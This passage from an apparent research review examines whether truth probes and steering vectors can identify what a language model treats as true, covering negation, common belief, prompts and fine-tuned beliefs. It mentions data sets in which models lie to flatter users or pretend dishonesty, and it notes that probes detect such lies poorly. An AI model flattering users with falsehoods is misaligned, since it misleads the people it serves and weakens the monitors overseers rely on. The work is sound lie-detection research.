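Even if a method separates concepts that were mixed together, statistics may not show which direction represents which concept. In the earlier example of truth (T) and negation (F), a researcher who recovers separate directions for T, F and T xor F still can't tell T from T xor F when T and F are fair and independent.

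A few labels would eliminate most of the 131,072 candidates, counting both signs of each component. If the unrelated components classified statements like independent coin tosses, the chance that any of them matched all 30 labels in a set of 30 would be about 1 in 8,000. But a real truth component would probably make some mistakes, so the researcher would have to look for the best match instead of a perfect one.

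Chance matches then become a problem. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied a common score that matches each true factor to the learned coordinate most correlated with it. For m random coordinates and n examples, the score is roughly √(2 log m / n). With 65,536 random coordinates and 100 labelled statements, that is 0.47, even though none of the coordinates is related to truth. With 1,000 statements, it falls to 0.15.

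More labels do not solve the problem when the factors are correlated. Joshi and colleagues found that the same score could reach 0.97 for a representation that still mixed strongly correlated factors.

The researcher must also decide what counts as one concept. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage obey two physical laws. Temperature and current determine the other two, so a list of two factors and a list of four can both be correct. They conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone. A model might likewise have one component for truth in general, or separate ones for arithmetic, geography and what a speaker would sincerely assert.

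The hardest candidates to eliminate are those that nearly always agree with truth, such as a component for common belief. As with the transfer results for CCS, researchers can distinguish common belief from truth only by using statements on which common belief is wrong, and the labels for those statements have to come from someone who knows it is wrong.

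## Which of these conditions could truth probing meet?

The recovery theorems apply to a truth probe only if the model has a truth variable and the researcher has pairs, an auxiliary variable, labels or interventions that separate that variable from everything else in the activations. Few researchers have checked whether truth probing meets these conditions, so the judgments below are our own unless we name a source.

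### Does a model have a single truth variable?

The best-known doubt concerns negation. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They concluded that the probe had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann saw this failure even when the training data included negated statements. They also warned that probes might track how widely people hold a belief.

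Bürger and colleagues reply that the activations contain two truth directions, and that training on affirmative statements mixes them. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average for the data set the statement comes from, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but the order reverses for negated statements. The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so t_P is the direction of T xor F from the earlier example.

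A probe that compares the average true and false affirmative statements finds the sum t_G + t_P. By our own calculation, its score for a negated statement, measured from the average, is

(t_G + t_P)·(τt_G − τt_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, reverses their labels if t_P is longer, and does no better than chance if the two are equally long.

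Whether t_G or t_P is longer depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassified almost all the negated versions. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and the probes transferred well. A failure on negated statements at an early layer therefore does not show that the model lacks a general truth variable. Probing too early a layer cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, however, because they used late layers of an older model, LLaMA-30B.

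Surface wording does not explain the transfer either. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier trained only on the words of city statements and their negations scored 0.50, or chance, on negated statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained on the activations of two Llama-2 models had reached 0.96 and 0.99 on the same task. A researcher on an earlier study of truth directions commented on *how well do truth probes generalise* that probes seemed to transfer better in larger Llama-2 models.

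A second reason for doubt is that truth directions respond to context, even when it is irrelevant. Schouten and colleagues gave four models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". This premise should raise the probe's score for the hypothesis, and relevant premises generally did change the scores. But unrelated premises and strings of random characters often changed them too.

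A truth probe should be sensitive to relevant context, because nobody can judge whether the children are wet without knowing which children. Schouten and colleagues also moved the premise's activations along the probe's direction, and their results suggest that this direction helps carry information from the premise to the hypothesis, so the model appears to use it. The harder problem is that "true" can mean several things in context. If a text asserts that Paris is in Spain, a model could represent what follows from the text, what the author believes, and what its own training data support. Schouten and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who used linear probes on short stories to read both the main character's beliefs and the facts of the story. A model can therefore represent more than one truth-like variable at a time.

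There may also be different kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. This is good evidence for a general truth variable, because a probe trained on one kind could not find a direction that the model uses only for another.

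The same probes scored about 0.55 on two sets of lies. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude from this that a general direction exists but is hard to find using data from one domain.

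We find this last step less convincing. Suppose the truth of arithmetic statements shifts only the first of two coordinates, and the truth of statements about cities shifts only the second. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both kinds of statement perfectly, although no single variable in the model represents truth for both. Ying and colleagues also count a true statement as a lie when the user has asked for falsehoods, so a probe that fits all their data sets cannot be detecting truth alone.

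Probes can also fail to generalize to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested claims about lists of cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. The best reply is that Poulis and colleagues labelled statements by the correct answer and did not check what the model itself would answer. If the model cannot count the cities, its activations may not represent the statement as either true or false.

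Some statements may be neither true nor false for the model. Tests of 16 open models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* suggest that the activations don't represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites. Its probing method allows "neither" as a third answer. CCS does not, because its confidence term pushes every pair towards a definite answer.

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma raises a logical objection. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma applies this to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE," which is false if the probe outputs TRUE and true if it outputs FALSE. A score of one half would resolve the ordinary liar sentence, but the paradox returns for a sentence stating that its own score is below one half. Jansma tried such sentences on a small probe for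 Qwen3.5-4B. The probe had classified 94% of 36 test sentences correctly, but its scores on the paradoxical ones were erratic.

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but a truth probe is meant to detect what the model treats as true. If it outputs FALSE for Jansma's sentence, it may be accurately reading a model that is wrong about that sentence, and a model can be wrong without contradiction. Jansma also accepts that truth probes can be useful, just as undecidable statements have not seriously hindered mathematics.

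*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it a "live hypothesis" that models represent truth, because tracking truth is useful in many contexts. We go further for short factual statements in the middle layers of the models tested, where we think the evidence favours a general truth variable. We don't think the evidence supports a single variable that also covers counting, role-play and flattery.

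### Pairs with a known effect on truth

Yes/no contrast pairs cannot separate truth from the final word, because the two always change together. The normalisation in CCS removes only the word's average effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem for sentiment and topic. If sentiment and topic both change in every comparison, the method recovers something that is neither.

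Other edits have an effect on truth that follows from their meaning, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether the original statement is true. Take the claim "The Orinoco is longer than the Danube". We can write four variants without looking up either river:

- **Paraphrase:** "The Danube is shorter than the Orinoco."
- **Negation:** "The Orinoco is not longer than the Danube."
- **Double negation:** "It is not the case that the Orinoco is not longer than the Danube."
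- **Opposite word:** "The Orinoco is shorter than the Danube." (This reverses the truth value unless the rivers are equally long.)

The table compares truth with three rivals:

| Edit | Truth | Presence of "not" | Truth with every "not" removed | Whether most people would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Negation | Reverses | Changes | Same | Reverses |
| Double negation | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
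| Opposite word | Reverses | Same | Reverses | Reverses |

Negated statements rule out a probe that reads the claim without its "not", and doubly negated statements rule out one that detects the word "not". Only the last column matches truth in every row, assuming people's beliefs about the rivers are coherent.

A small change to Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem would put these edits to use, though we know of no test of it. For two versions of a statement with scores s and s′, add −2ss′ to the objective if the edit reverses truth and +2ss′ if it preserves truth. Suppose a researcher uses the original, its negation and its double negation, and compares the original with each of the others:

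| Feature | Three scores | From negation | From double negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, −1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Truth with every "not" removed | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Presence of "not" | −1.33, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.78 | −1.78 | 0 |
| A coherent belief | 1, −1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The scores for "not" are −1, 1 and 1, minus their average. Using negation alone would reward a detector for "not" almost as much as a truth detector, but adding double negation exactly cancels the reward for detecting "not".

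No set of such edits can distinguish truth from a coherent set of mistaken beliefs, because the many consistent truth assignments, correct or not, all respond to each edit in the same way. *Social Priors* (2026) deliberately created such a case. It used language models, each fine-tuned to hold one of four invented worlds true, and applied Bürger and colleagues' direction to claims about each world and, as a check, to their negations. Negating a claim should lower the score if the claim comes from the model's own world and raise it if the claim comes from one of the other three. A model that passes this check has a coherent view of a world that doesn't exist, but the same pattern would appear if the model merely attributed that view to a character.

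Researchers can still rule out some characters. In Farquhar and colleagues' film reviews, replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice thinks it is negative" leaves the review's sentiment unchanged. A researcher can therefore add pairs that differ only in Alice's opinion and require the probe to give both the same score. This rules out Alice and would rule out anyone else whose opinion the text states. It doesn't rule out viewpoints that no edit can vary independently, such as common belief, expert consensus or the opinion of the typical author. For example, we can't change whether most people agree with a claim about two rivers without changing the claim.

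The method also assumes the model treats paraphrases as equivalent. If a probe gives two paraphrases different scores, it may be reading the wrong feature, or the model may really have assessed one wording as true and the other as false. Double negation is especially risky because it produces awkward, rare sentences. A researcher could check by asking the model whether the two versions mean the same thing and keeping only the pairs for which it answers yes.

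### Topic, source, speaker and prompt

To serve as an auxiliary variable, some known property of the data has to change how often statements are true in the model's view. The activations must encode truth in the same way at every value of that property. Truth must also be independent of the other factors once the value is known. Topic, source, speaker and prompt are the obvious candidates, and fine-tuning offers a fifth:

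| Auxiliary variable | Shifts truth? | Leaves the encoding fixed? | Keeps other features independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sometimes | For simple facts | Unlikely |
| Source reliability | Yes | Probably | No |
| Speaker | If some speakers lie or err | No | No |
| Prompt | Not the facts | No | No more than before |
| Fine-tuned belief | Yes | Apparently | Partly |

**Topic.** Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G with one topic left out and found that t_G still separated true from false statements on that topic, with an AUROC close to 1. The encoding therefore seems stable across simple topics. The share of true statements may differ between topics in ordinary text, but researchers often remove this difference by balancing their data, as Poulis and colleagues did. Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because true statements tend to contain familiar combinations of words within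 any topic. For example, "Paris" appears with "France" far more often than with "Spain".

**Source reliability.** An encyclopedia contains a larger share of true statements than a rumour site. The theorems allow the two to differ in style as well, but require truth to be independent of everything else within each source. Suppose 60% of the statements on the rumour site are true, 60% are widely believed, and the two properties agree for 90% of the statements. Truth and popular belief then have a correlation of 0.79 within that source, when it should be zero. Reliability might help to name a component after some other method has separated it, since truth should be more common in the encyclopedia, but popular belief would probably be more common there too.

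A researcher could avoid differences in style between sources by attaching source names to statements at random. Each source would then have the same share of true statements, so the names would change the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, but not whether it is true.

**Speaker.** Changing the speaker also changes the speaker's beliefs, which are one of the alternatives to truth that the probe needs to rule out. The encoding may change too. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. They infer that training the model as an assistant moves its representation of flattering lies further from its representations of other falsehoods.

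**Prompt.** Putting the same statements after different instructions leaves the facts unchanged but may affect whether the model evaluates the statements. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with ones that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes for the two formats were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy on the other format at some layers.

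The angle between two probes doesn't by itself show that the encoding changed. If two coordinates of the activations are always equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but give every statement the same score. Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting the comparison by how much the activations vary in each direction. Their weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between data sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In Poulis and colleagues' case, the loss of accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of a changed encoding than the angle is.

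The most promising candidate is a set of copies of one model, each trained to believe something different. Giving every copy the same statements keeps wording, topic and popular belief fixed while the model's own view changes. The models in *Social Priors* come close to this design. The direction, taken from the original Qwen3-32B and kept frozen, had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 other true and false statements across 15 models, with a median of 0.96, so fine-tuning had apparently left most of the encoding in place.

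This approach also gives the researcher some control over what the model believes, including things that annotators know to be false, whereas labels reflect only what annotators believe. The main confounder is familiarity, because a model will have seen more text about its own world than about the others. A control group of models could train on the same text with a clear statement that it is fiction. If the probe measures belief rather than familiarity, its scores should rise much less in the control group. We would also want to check that the trained models hold the belief and are not playing a role, for example by testing whether they rely on it in tasks that never mention the invented world.

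### Labels on questions people can answer

The general theorems don't identify what each component represents, but a few labels can help considerably in identifying one. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty multiple-choice questions to find a direction in each of five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. For each question, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong answers from the activation of the right answer, then averaged these differences across questions. On new questions, they chose the answer whose activation lay furthest along this direction.

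On a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 41% to 61% for the smaller Qwen model and from 48% to 80% for the larger one. The lower figures come from choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Doubling the number of questions from 50 to 100 did not help in the two models for which the comparison is reported. A logistic regression trained on the same fifty questions came within 2.1 percentage points. Each question had one right answer and usually three wrong ones, so the fifty questions provided about 200 labelled answers.

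The direction did less well at judging single answers. It separated right from wrong answers across all the questions with an AUROC of 0.693 in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. It failed on answers that a model wrote freely. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five such answers, accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%, while perfect choices would have given 46.7%.

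The most informative test uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The direction from the science questions improved accuracy there by 5 to 13 points in three models, while a direction from fifty TruthfulQA questions improved it by 38 to 45 points. On most science questions, the right answer is also the one that educated people accept, so the science labels do little to help the probe distinguish truth from accepted belief.

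The algebra of negation applies again. Suppose truth shifts the activations by ±t and popular belief by ±b. If the two agree on every labelled statement, comparing true with false statements gives the direction t + b. Where they disagree, the score of a statement is proportional to

(t + b)·(τt − τb) = τ(‖t‖² − ‖b‖²)

If the model encodes popular belief more strongly than truth, the probe will classify every popular myth as true. A second set of labels, on statements where truth and popular belief disagree, gives t − b, the truth direction minus the popular-belief direction. Averaging this with the first probe's direction, t + b, gives a direction proportional to t.

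A random sample is unlikely to contain enough of these statements. If popular belief is wrong about 1% of everyday questions, fifty random questions have a 61% chance of including none of them. The researcher has to look for them, as TruthfulQA did, and both the choice of statements and their labels then depend on human judgement.

Armstrong and colleagues' result is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. They describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones, which could mean the direction tracks cautious phrasing. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers, like the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, would show how much of the gain could come from phrasing.

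Expert labels separate truth from popular belief, but not from expert belief. Where nobody knows the answer, there are no labels to correct a probe that tracks expert belief instead of truth. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related result about training. If a supervisor can't check whether an answer draws on what the model has learned or is made up, both kinds of answer get the same reward, so training can't favour honesty. The same limit applies to a probe whose annotators can't tell a true statement from a plausible invention.

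Statements that are hard to judge but easy to check can extend the limit. Few people could tell at a glance whether 8,051 is prime, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. A researcher could train a probe on easy statements, then test it on statements that annotators misjudged before seeing the proof. This only works if the model can do the task, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single-step arithmetic did much worse on two or three steps.

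### Interventions on activations

A probe reads a model's activations, while an intervention changes them and measures the effect on the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues stress that the two methods support different claims. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher can conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that this intervention affects refusals under the tested conditions, but not that it has found the only mechanism. The same limits apply when researchers study what a model treats as true.

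The usual intervention is steering, which adds a vector v to the activations with some strength α. For small changes, the output scores of the tokens change by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses this approximation to show why v may not be unique. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

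J(v + v₀) = Jv

Because v and v + v₀ produce the same outputs, no behavioural test can distinguish them. In the experiments, adding random perpendicular vectors barely changed the outputs' classifier scores for truthfulness and four other traits.

The logic is sound if such a v₀ exists, but the evidence that many exist is weak. J depends on the prompt, so the same v₀ must have no effect on the output for every prompt, and the proof does not establish this. The estimate of how many directions have no effect comes from counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. Two hundred prompts can vary in at most 200 directions, so at least 3,896 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have appeared to have no effect, regardless of how the model used them. The count also measures variation in the activations rather than influence on the output.

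Direct measurements of the output scores suggest the opposite. For truthfulness on the Qwen model, adding v moved the scores by 113 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 118, so the perpendicular vector had about as large an effect as v. The paper emphasises that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores more than adding the perpendicular one did. But two unrelated vectors of equal length are about √2 times as far apart as either is long, so the ratio of the perpendicular vector's effect to the replacement's effect should be about 0.71 even if the model responds equally to every direction. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so vector length does not fully explain them.

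Even a perfectly determined steering vector might not be the right probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better along directions close to the difference between the two classes' averages.

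A small example of our own shows why. Suppose truth shifts only the first of two coordinates, and both contain noise with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. We should steer the model by moving the first coordinate, but the best probe also subtracts 0.8 times the second, because that cancels much of the noise. This probe, (1, −0.8), is 39 degrees away from the direction in which truth moves the activations. A researcher who knows the covariance of the activations can convert one direction into the other, so the difference is not itself a failure of identifiability. But a good probe can read the right variable and still be a poor steering vector.

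Which behaviour we measure matters more for truth. If moving the activations along a vector makes a model answer "true" more often, the vector might represent truth, agreement with the user or a preference for the word "true". Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one domain made models more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced performance. The direction that best fits our idea of a general truth variable may therefore have little to do with how the model produces true answers.

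The conclusions a model draws after an intervention are a better test than its answers. Schouten and colleagues intervened on a premise and looked for a change in the hypothesis. We suggest repeating this with several speakers. If an intervention makes a model treat "Paris is in Spain" as true, then a tour guide, a geography teacher and a banker in separate texts should all start to assume that Parisians live under Spanish law, whereas an intervention on one character's beliefs should affect only that character. The test could still fail to separate truth from common belief, because well-informed speakers usually know both, so a researcher would also need to use questions on which the two differ.

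### Conditions, verdicts and tests

| Condition | What would satisfy it | Does truth probing meet it? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has one truth variable | One quantity that tracks the model's view across topics, tasks and contexts | Probably for short factual statements in middle layers, but not shown for counting, role-play or flattery | Train on one kind of statement and test on others at every layer, after checking that the model can do the task |
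| Truth sometimes changes without each rival | Paraphrases, negations, double negations, opposite words and swapped opinions | Yes for wording and stated opinions, no for common or expert belief | Apply the edits to new statements and compare the changes in score with the known effects |
| An auxiliary variable shifts truth, with a fixed encoding and independent factors | Copies of a model trained to hold different beliefs | Not with topic, source, speaker or prompt, but perhaps with fine-tuned beliefs | Check a frozen probe on unrelated statements, and add a control group trained on the same text as fiction |
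| Labels distinguish truth from human belief | Correct labels on statements that annotators would otherwise get wrong | Only where someone can establish the answer | Use known misconceptions and problems that are hard to judge but easy to check |
| An intervention singles out the truth variable | A change that affects everything that depends on truth, and nothing else | Not yet | Change one premise and follow its consequences across speakers, with perpendicular vectors of equal length as controls |
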